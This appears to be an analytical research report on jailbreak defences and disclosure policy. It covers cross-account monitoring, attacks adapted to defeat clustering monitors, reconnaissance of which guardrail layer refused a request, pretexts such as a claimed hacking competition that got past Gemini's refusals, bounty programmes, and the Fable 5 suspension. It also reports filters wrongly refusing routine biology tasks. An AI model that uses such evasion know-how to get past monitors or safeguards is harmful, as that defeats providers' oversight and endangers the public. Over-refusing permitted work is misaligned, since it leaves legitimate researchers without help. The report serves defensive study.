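Attackers can respond by opening more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. If an attacker spread 660,000 queries evenly over 20,000 accounts, each account would send 33. If a tenth of the queries were flagged, each account would have about three flags. Three flags in 33 queries is still unusual for an honest user, but a provider that closed every account after three flags would shut out many people who work in sensitive fields.

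### Patterns across accounts

A provider can also pool evidence from different accounts. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns partly this way. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns.

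Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that links similar requests from different users as they arrive. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones. When a group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack. In tests on cyberattacks that had been split into innocent-looking pieces and sent from separate accounts, the monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

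The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. But the simulated traffic contained only 10 or 100 honest conversations for each harmful one. At a large provider, attacks will usually make up a far smaller share, and the researchers found that the monitor's advantage shrank as honest traffic grew.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026), Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a monitor of the same type against Boundary Point Jailbreaking and PAIR, an older attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the defence let a harmful request through. Grouping similar requests cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0% and that of PAIR from 80% to 9%. Once the monitor had blocked the group containing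 an attack's queries, it blocked every further query, so the attack program could learn nothing more from the responses.

The researchers then adapted the attacks to the monitor, and success rates rose to as much as 100%. Such a monitor has to group an attack's queries together and recognise the group as harmful, and the adapted attacks could defeat either step. The researchers also found that an attacker can turn the defence against honest users by getting a group of ordinary requests blocked. Everyone who asks about that subject then gets a refusal, and the provider may have to switch the monitor off.

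These results don't show that a real provider's monitoring would fail so completely. The defence in the study saw only the text of the requests, while a provider also knows who paid, from which address and when. The measurements of attack success included no traffic from honest users, and in the main test of one adapted attack, the attacker knew the monitor's settings. Still, the results are a reason not to treat batch-level monitoring as a finished solution only nine months after UK AISI recommended it.

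Honest users can also repeat themselves. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives an example from image recognition: a detector of repeated probing may flag successive frames from a security camera as an attack because they look so alike. A company that sends the same form letter through a chatbot thousands of times a day could set off the same false alarm. Monitoring also requires the provider to keep and compare people's requests, which some customers pay to avoid. When OpenAI has agreed not to retain an organisation's data, it adds checks on that organisation's individual requests.

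Batch-level monitoring works best while an attacker is still searching on the provider's own system, and an attack developed elsewhere is harder to catch. STACK's stand-in version sends the target only about 40 queries for each harmful request. If most of those drew a flag, the account would look as suspicious as in the example above, but the attacker might have the answer within minutes, long before a seven-day warning period ended. Many of the 40 may draw no flag, because the attack is built to get past the filters and a query can fail because the model declines it, not because a filter catches it. Someone who obtains a finished universal jailbreak from another person may succeed on the first try and leave no flags.

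### What refusals cost honest users

False flags affect some users more than others, although the example with one false flag in 1,000 exchanges assumes they are spread evenly. Wintermute and colleagues also gave the agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most configurations refused these legitimate tasks at least as often as tasks with a hidden hazard.

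Provider filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for instance, OpenAI's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The 4% slightly understates the model's tendency to refuse, because the filtered tasks never reached it. It refused about 7% of the tasks that did.

A biologist with a 40% block rate would collect 400 flags in 1,000 exchanges and look exactly like the attacker in the example. Real biologists will usually see fewer flags, since the researchers chose tasks that mention things like toxins and viruses, and they stress that the tasks aren't perfectly safe. But people who do biology all day are the most likely to set off a biology filter by mistake, so account bans based on a simple count of flags would affect them first.

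A block can also disrupt an agent's work more than a chat, because one refusal may end a task with many steps. The benchmark, released in July 2026, didn't cover Fable 5, whose biology filter Anthropic relaxed a month later.

A lower refusal rate isn't necessarily better. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 models, warns that ranking models by refusal rate alone hides important differences in how they treat dangerous requests. It also notes that developers advertise falling rates of false refusals in science without shared evidence to support the claims.

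### Explaining a refusal or hiding its origin

People who are wrongly blocked want to know why. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, and developers can trigger it by accident, such as by asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. Anthropic tells them to change the prompt because resending it won't help. A developer who saw only a polite refusal, without the category, might spend days looking for the problem in the wrong place.

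Outside researchers also need the labels that help attackers choose a target, and these labels help the public hold providers to account. Wintermute and colleagues separated filter blocks from model refusals by looking for each provider's characteristic message or field. If every refusal had looked the same, they could still have reported that GPT-5.5 refused 44% of the routine tasks, but not that the filter caused nearly all of those refusals.

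Anthropic tried hiding a safeguard when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's 319-page safety document disclosed that the system would make the model less useful for some work on advanced AI without telling the user. Researchers objected loudly, and the company dropped the secrecy within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that blocked requests would move visibly to another model and API users would get a reason.

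*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the trade-off between visible and hidden safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic now calls this "the wrong tradeoff".

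McKenzie and colleagues propose a much milder scheme, in which users would always know that the system had refused but not which layer had done so. Users who are plainly refused can complain or go elsewhere, which they can't do when they are silently given worse answers. The backlash against Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to refusals that merely look alike.

A provider can also hide which layer refused a request from the public while still recording it internally. For every request, it can log the layer that refused, the category and the filter's score, and show the user only the refusal and a reference number. Much of this already exists. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask users who think a block is mistaken to send the request's ID to their support teams, who could use it to look up the cause. The provider could also publish the total number of refusals by each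 layer, which would give researchers some of the information they'd lose.

Sending people to support is slower than returning a label, and an attacker can write to support too. A better compromise may be to give detailed reasons only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI already reviews security professionals for access to its more capable cyber models, and Anthropic says it will block high-risk security work until it can better limit access to people it trusts. But a student or an independent researcher may struggle to pass such a check, and would then get the vaguest refusals.

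### Is hiding the layer just security through obscurity?

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a pipeline isn't safe if its safety depends on attackers being unable to tell its layers apart, and Hackett and Garraghan's results suggest that telling them apart isn't hard. Hiding which layer blocked a request could even do harm if a developer relied on it and put off fixing a weak filter.

A secret can still be useful without being the main defence. It may force an attacker to make more attempts, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. In the idealised three-layer pipeline from earlier, an attacker needs about 300 attempts if they can see which layer refused and a million if they can't. If the provider closes an account after ten failures, the first attacker needs 30 accounts and the second needs 100,000. The reseller network that Anthropic described could easily supply 30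 accounts, but it would have to replace its stock several times to supply 100,000.

Real differences will be smaller. If a solved layer stays solved only a tenth of the time, an attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt needs 11,100 attempts, or 1,110 accounts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking shows that a clever search with only yes-or-no feedback can do far better than blind guessing. No one has measured how many extra attempts an attacker would need against a real system whose refusals all look alike.

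Hiding which layer refused a request seems worthwhile where it does little harm to honest users, as with anonymous accounts that repeatedly trigger the most serious categories. It makes less sense for broad filters that often block legitimate work, because the people who need an explanation probably far outnumber the attackers. In either case, the provider should tell its own testers which layer refused. Otherwise, an attack may fail only because the testers guessed the wrong layer, and they would miss a weakness that an attacker who guessed correctly could exploit.

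## Does publishing such methods help defenders or attackers more?

A researcher who finds a way past a defence can publish anything from a one-line warning to a prompt that works when pasted into a chatbot. Who benefits depends on what the researcher publishes, so a good argument for publishing a measurement may not justify publishing a prompt.

### What there is to publish

Publishing only the fact that a weakness exists usually reveals the least. For example, operators can act on Zhang and colleagues' warning that a guardrail may be responsible for few of a system's refusals, while an attacker learns almost nothing from it. But sometimes the fact reveals the attack method, as with the finding that text-only guardrails miss harmful requests in pictures.

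Measured results can also help an attacker. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested jailbreaks on eight models that anyone can download. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11% to 19%, and it gives each model an overall grade. It withholds each model's results by category of harm, which would show an attacker which model to use for which purpose.

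The immediate reason was that their automated judge still made too many mistakes to support such detailed claims. They also considered the worst realistic harm in each category, assuming that nobody can take back a published result. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they don't expect to ever publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each model once they can give margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse would find those results valuable.

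Publishing a description of the general method helps anyone who can turn it into a working program, including other researchers, testing companies and skilled attackers. Publishing the code also helps people who couldn't have written it, and publishing a working prompt helps even people with no technical skill.

Publishing the exact prompts helps defenders less than attackers. A developer may need the prompts to reproduce a failure and train its filters, but the researcher can send them privately. Publishing them can even make defenders worse off, since a developer could train its model to refuse those prompts and then score well on the test without making the model any safer. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts and code partly for this reason.

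A researcher could also publish a map of one named product's defences. The product's owner already has this information, although a business that bought the product may not. The map saves an attacker a short reconnaissance run like Hackett and Garraghan's, and it goes out of date when the product changes. Publishing the method instead lets testers map the current defences of any system they're responsible for.

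### The case for publishing

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone could misuse their attack program, but they judge that withholding the results would be more dangerous. They argue that without capable public testing tools, people will keep building and deploying defences that only appear robust. Their results support this, since most of the defences they broke had looked nearly perfect in the original tests.

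The argument for publishing is stronger for test results and methods than for prompts that currently work against a live product. A company choosing a filter needs to know that it fails under determined attack, and other testers need enough of the method to try it on their own defences, but neither needs the working prompts.

Hackett and Garraghan argue that testers who can't tell which layer blocked a prompt may underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do. In a summary on Mindgard's website, they accept that reconnaissance "makes automated attacks more effective" but say it also makes the resulting assessment more realistic. The abstract of their paper likewise presents the method as help for researchers who imitate attackers. Neither text discusses how criminals might use it.

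The argument that defenders need the same feedback as attackers favours publication only where testers can't get that feedback from the developer. A developer can give its hired testers the logs, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system, so those testers don't need a published method. The testers who do need one are independent researchers and businesses that have bought a chatbot with somebody else's guardrail in it and want to check what the guardrail detects.

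### The case against publishing

Automation reduces the skill an attacker needs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a team of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper and writes a working program from it. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each, with no human writing code. They could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. The reproductions' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, in either direction. The agents ran on models from late 2025, and today's models are considerably better at programming.

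Withholding code therefore protects much less than it used to. It would probably be more effective to withhold the wording of the prompts. The agents copied prompt templates from the papers word for word, because much of a jailbreak's logic is often in its wording, and they would have had less to work with without the templates.

*Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a similar system, which converts jailbreak papers into reusable testing modules. The paper acknowledges in its declarations that the system could aid misuse by making known attacks easier to reproduce and run in batches.

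Publishing a method also affects more products than publishing a single flaw. Hackett and Garraghan's method worked on every guardrail they tried, so no single developer can respond for all the affected products. The available responses are incomplete and can withhold useful information from honest customers.

The most direct evidence that disclosure helps attackers comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more potential targets, and carry a higher risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported. A specific software flaw is more like a working jailbreak than a method for identifying the refusing layer, so the study is mainly evidence against publishing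 prompts.

### Would attackers find it anyway, and can defenders fix it?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the vendor time to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying that custom to AI without checking that it fits. The custom works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

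Their framework compares how much a publication helps each side. For attackers, it asks two things:

- Would they get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other?
- Could they understand and apply the publication, and what else would they need?

It asks the same about defenders and adds three more questions: how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

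People who could discover the knowledge themselves gain little from its publication, and people who can't apply it gain nothing. Publication most helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An original insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves. Code mostly helps less skilled people, because skilled readers could have written it from the paper. Agents that turn papers into programs weaken this distinction, because they let less skilled readers use a method published without code.

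The framework leaves out the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing or that earlier papers already contain most of it. If every group reasoned this way, the field would publish everything. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the entire field to adopt.

Attackers could probably have worked out for themselves a reconnaissance method for detecting whether a filter blocked a request. The statistical tests are standard, error codes and response times are obvious places to look, and several large providers document which refusals come from a filter. The method is easy to apply, but it isn't enough for an attack, because the attacker still has to get past the filter.

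Publishing such a method helps outside testers and business customers learn about a system's defences, which its developer already knows. The solutions are partial, and each operator would have to adopt them separately. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example with the same difficulty. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a reconnaissance method is less serious, because identifying defences does not by itself get past them.

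Few attackers would find a working universal jailbreak for a well-defended system on their own. Even UK AISI's researchers needed months to develop their automated attack. But once the jailbreak prompt is public, using it takes almost no skill. The developer is the defender who most needs the prompt, and the researcher can send it to them privately.

The jailbreak is at least easier to fix than the reconnaissance method. A company that runs its own model can train a classifier to recognise the jailbreak and protect every user at once, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. This fix is less complete than a software patch because a variation of the jailbreak may still work, and it doesn't protect models that people have already downloaded.

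Publishing a jailbreak is much safer after the developer has fixed it. Suppose attackers would find a jailbreak in 12 months and the developer would find it in 18. Once the developer knows about it, a fix takes two months.

| What the researcher does | How long attackers have a working jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 8 months (from month 12 to month 20) |
| Publishes at once | 2 months |
| Tells the developer, then publishes after the fix | 0 months |

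With these invented figures, publishing at once is better than silence, as supporters of openness would expect, but telling the developer first is better than either. Telling the developer first and waiting for a fix doesn't work for a reconnaissance method, because there is no complete fix. If attackers would have worked out the method in three months, publishing it immediately gives them three extra months of use, but it also gives testers the method immediately.

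### Can attackers learn the secret by probing?

Peter Swire, a legal scholar, approached the question through two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, contrasts the computer-security saying that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. His answer was that disclosure has two separate effects, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises as helping the attackers and helping the defence. Each can be large or small, which gives four cases:

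| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that reveals where its landmines are helps only the enemy, because its own commanders already know. Publishing the code of a widely used program can help defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably find many of the flaws anyway, and thousands of programmers may be able to fix them.

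Secrecy works best against a first attack and is worth much less when attackers can test a defence repeatedly at low cost and learn from each attempt. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a model with a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Kaneko and Baldwin measure something very similar for language models in bits per query. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton University blog, adds that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

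By this standard, the layout of a safeguard pipeline is hard to keep secret. If 40 prompts can reveal it, leaving the method unpublished protects very little. The people who could use the method for defence also work at many different companies and universities, and no channel reaches all of them without reaching attackers too. The reconnaissance method therefore fits the open-source case. If knowing which layer refused a prompt turned out to save attackers a great deal of effort, the method would fit the information-sharing case instead, where both sides gain a lot and the choice is harder.

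A universal jailbreak for a hosted model fits Swire's military case, in which disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. Probing for one is expensive and likely to get an attacker's accounts banned. Researchers can report it directly to the developer, who can fix it. Even when discussing openness, Swire excludes passwords and safe combinations, and a working jailbreak is much like a safe combination. The answer is less clear for downloadable models, because many separate operators need the warning and nobody can repair every copy.

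Both frameworks count against publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. They differ more on whether to publish reconnaissance methods. Shevlane and Dafoe's emphasis on solutions suggests that publishing is risky, since defenders can't fully remove the signals these methods use, while Swire's emphasis on probing suggests that secrecy is pointless. Swire's consideration seems stronger here, because an attacker can learn in an afternoon what a withheld paper would have revealed. It would weaken if providers found a way to make even a short reconnaissance run difficult.

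Neither framework produces a number. Swire ranks each effect only as high or low, so two people who disagree about how much effort reconnaissance saves can apply his model correctly and reach different answers. Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and their tentative conclusion that publication does net harm in a significant fraction of cases concerns AI research in general. Much of their argument rests on AI that imitates people, such as voice cloning. Those cases differ from jailbreaks because a company can retrain a filter, but people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

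### How researchers justify publication

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use language models to break into computer systems. Thirteen of the prototypes came with some discussion of ethics, and ten papers released their code in full. The most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that the work would help defenders prepare. In 20% of cases, the researchers said their tool wasn't yet sophisticated enough for real attacks. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board, and only three offered concrete help with detecting or repairing the weaknesses the tool exploited.

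Some justifications for publishing were hard to reconcile with the results. One paper reported that its system let language models complete multistage attacks in five of ten realistic test environments and at least partly succeed in nine. Its ethics section argued that the system could do only limited harm because it had few attack capabilities.

Happe and Cito lean towards openness, comparing these prototypes to the general-purpose testing tools that security professionals already release publicly. They have a stake in the question, since three of the 16 papers surveyed are their own and the survey closes with a quotation from one of them. Their sample covers hacking tools, not jailbreaks. Counting ethics statements shows how researchers defend publication, but not whether it turned out well.

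Recent jailbreak papers use similar reasoning but make different decisions about what to publish. *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds the exact prompts that worked, and explains that no developer received advance notice because the type of weakness was already public. *REPRO* (2026) prints one complete attack with the model's response. According to its ethics section, the benefits outweigh the harm, particularly because manual testing and simpler automated methods are already widely available.

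Both rely on the existence of earlier work, which Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept as a reason to publish. Their rule seems too strict when the knowledge is already public, because withholding a paper can't make it secret again. But the existence of similar attacks doesn't show that a new one adds nothing, and that is hard to argue for an attack presented as an improvement.

Removing harmful content is another common precaution. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) comes with a public library of attack templates from which the researchers removed any harmful requests. They released the library while they were still in discussions with four developers. Removing the requests protects less than it seems to, because an attacker already has a harmful request in mind and lacks only the template. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*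 (2026) is more careful, treating prompts, logs and stored strategies as sensitive in themselves and calling for access controls as well as the removal of dangerous details.

### Do malicious users take up jailbreak research?

Reports from developers show that malicious users get past safeguards, mostly by simple means. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as a security expert and then asked for help finding vulnerabilities in routers and similar devices. Google's analysts call this a simple technique, and nobody would need a research paper to think of it.

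In an earlier case reported by Google, Gemini refused someone's request to find weaknesses in a compromised system. The person asked again, claiming to be in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. They kept using this story for several weeks. The person adapted to the refusal by hand, apparently without working out which layer of defence had blocked the first request.

There is better evidence that attackers use public code. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a suspected China-linked attacker used Hexstrike and Strix, two publicly available AI hacking tools, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Other attackers experimented with a plugin from the code-sharing site GitHub that gives a model information on more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. None of these is a jailbreak tool, but these cases show that attackers adopt useful ready-made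 programs, which is a reason to be more cautious about publishing code than papers.

Less skilled attackers can also buy what others have built. Google describes underground markets that sell AI tools for phishing, malware and vulnerability research. If one capable seller turned a published jailbreak method into a product, buyers wouldn't need to read the paper or have an AI agent reproduce it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved the more heavily guarded Fable or the Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards may have sent attackers elsewhere,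 but Fable 5 also came out only in June, which left less time to misuse it. According to CyberScoop, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, a growing number of people could apply a published attack.

There is therefore little evidence that malicious users take up jailbreak research. None of the cases above connects an attacker's method to a jailbreak paper, and none describes an attacker identifying which layer refused a request before choosing an attack. This is only weak reassurance, because developers see a user's prompts but not where the user learned them, and threat reports don't include attackers who succeed unnoticed. Attackers may also have had little need for research while a made-up competition was enough to get past safeguards, but they will need it more as safeguards improve.

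Developers could search their own logs for the distinctive wording or structure of a published attack and count how often it appeared before and after the paper came out, excluding known researchers. An increase would be fairly direct evidence that people were using the published attack, though the search would miss anyone who had rewritten it. Comparing papers that included code or templates with papers that didn't would also show whether withholding them makes any difference.

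## How are such findings disclosed today?

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer about a weakness first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. People who find ordinary software flaws can often get these terms. In its security bounty rules, for example, Anthropic states that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly. The terms for jailbreaks are different and depend on the developer and the kind of harm.

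### Bounties for biology jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both have dealt with developers over jailbreaks, so they know the reporting channels well and have a stake in changing them.

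Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new one, compared with $15,000 in August 2024. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model protected by the current classifiers. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays accordingly.

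In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The earlier round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt to get answers to all five biology questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation.

Participants in both schemes must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets them say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need its consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has fixed, or any details of the classifiers. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

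Some secrecy is sensible, because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these secrecy agreements have no end date. Under the older custom in software security, researchers kept quiet for a few months and could still warn other affected companies privately. The AI agreements don't make clear whether a researcher can tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

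Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Outsiders can't easily check the developers' motives, but the ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. A variation of a fixed jailbreak may still work, which is a good reason to withhold the prompt but not to hide that the jailbreak existed or how long the fix took.

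### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Researchers who don't want to sign, or whose applications fail, have few other options. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks. For example, it accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks someone else's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time.

Google's AI bug bounty also excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants the programme to collect reports of security flaws and abuse, and asks people to report harmful content through its products instead.

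Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried to report a jailbreak to Google. A thumbs-down button let them label a response as unsafe, but Google didn't acknowledge the report or provide a way to follow it up. A separate form for unlawful content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither option let them describe the method behind a response, so Google could learn about one harmful answer but not the jailbreak that could produce thousands more.

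Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* notes that the same input may not get the same response twice. Staff who can't reproduce a reported problem therefore don't know whether the report is wrong or the problem is rare. If it appears once in a hundred tries, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is a fair reason to reject unreliable jailbreaks but not all jailbreaks, since Google could set a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does for attacks on agents.

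xAI, now called SpaceXAI, directs jailbreak reports to a safety email address and keeps its bounty for other security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, along with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. The company may still have acted on the report, since its later models resisted the jailbreak much better, but the sender had no way of knowing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks too.

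One proposed reason for the silence is fear of lawsuits. If a jailbreak later contributed to serious harm, a written record that the developer knew about it could help the victims prove negligence. The evidence cited for this fear is that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability, though it later withdrew its support. This makes the explanation plausible, but doesn't show that any developer ignored a report for that reason.

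Researchers worry about legal risk because testing a model for harmful answers generally breaks the developer's usage policy. Companies' promises of legal protection to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

Someone who wants payment can also go to a third party such as 0DIN, whose bounty covers many models and applications. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI's top reward is at least 50 times as much but requires a much harder result.

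### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a major commercial model went offline because of a disagreement over one reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

US officials then learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the order as the first use of export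 controls to restrict an AI model.

According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed at Fable 5's launch that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Finding another jailbreak was therefore unremarkable in itself, and the dispute was about how much the reported one could help an attacker.

In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Anthropic called the technique "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

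The administration gave more weight to the report, which it attributed to a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately. Anthropic's timeline doesn't include an earlier request.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. By her account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

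Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Security teams find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

Her argument is convincing about the value of the work, but less so about whether it was a jailbreak. The model had refused one request, and the researchers got similar help by asking differently, which is what "jailbreak" usually means. A script that tests a repair can sometimes also show how to attack an unrepaired copy. But weaker models matched the results in Anthropic's later tests, which supports her view that the episode gave attackers little. It could therefore have been a jailbreak, as the government said, but a minor one, as Anthropic said.

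Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a classifier to block the technique. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's agreement would count for more than the company's own assessment because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but it made Fable 5 unavailable for more than two weeks and led to a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

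### How the draft severity scale works

The five-level draft scale that Anthropic published in July is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. An assessor places a jailbreak on it by adding up scores on four measures:

- For capability gain, the top score of 4 goes to expert-level results, or substantial help to experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- For breadth, a technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
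- For ease of weaponisation, the score is higher if someone who already knows the technique needs little effort or skill to use it in an attack.
- For discoverability, a public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The total determines a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is exceptionally dangerous, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

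Capability gain matters more than the other measures, because a jailbreak that scores 0 on it is rated informational without further assessment. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably score at or near 0, since several weaker models could do the same work. The scale Anthropic proposed therefore supported its own side of the argument. Measuring what an attacker gains is still sensible, but other organisations need to agree on how to do it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping with the draft, and OpenAI reported in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

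The rating depends partly on what the finder does, because the same jailbreak can score 0 for discoverability while the finder keeps it confidential and full marks once it appears online. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak, but anyone using the scale to decide whether publication is safe would need to calculate the rating twice, once as things stand and once as they would be after publication.

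CNAS proposes four measures. Three roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this, although an agent that stays jailbroken could carry out many steps of an attack itself.

### An open channel for cyber jailbreaks

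When access to Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

Anthropic lets people who find cyber jailbreaks publish them. This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that the company doesn't pay for the findings. It pays up to $35,000 for a biology jailbreak, but the finder has to stay silent about it.

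Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to political pressure. The timing supports them, as Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted the export controls. Anthropic might also think biology needs stricter secrecy, since a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model exposes, but nobody can repair human biology in the same way. That would justify withholding prompts and answers for longer, but it wouldn't explain why a researcher needs permission to mention that a fixed jailbreak existed.

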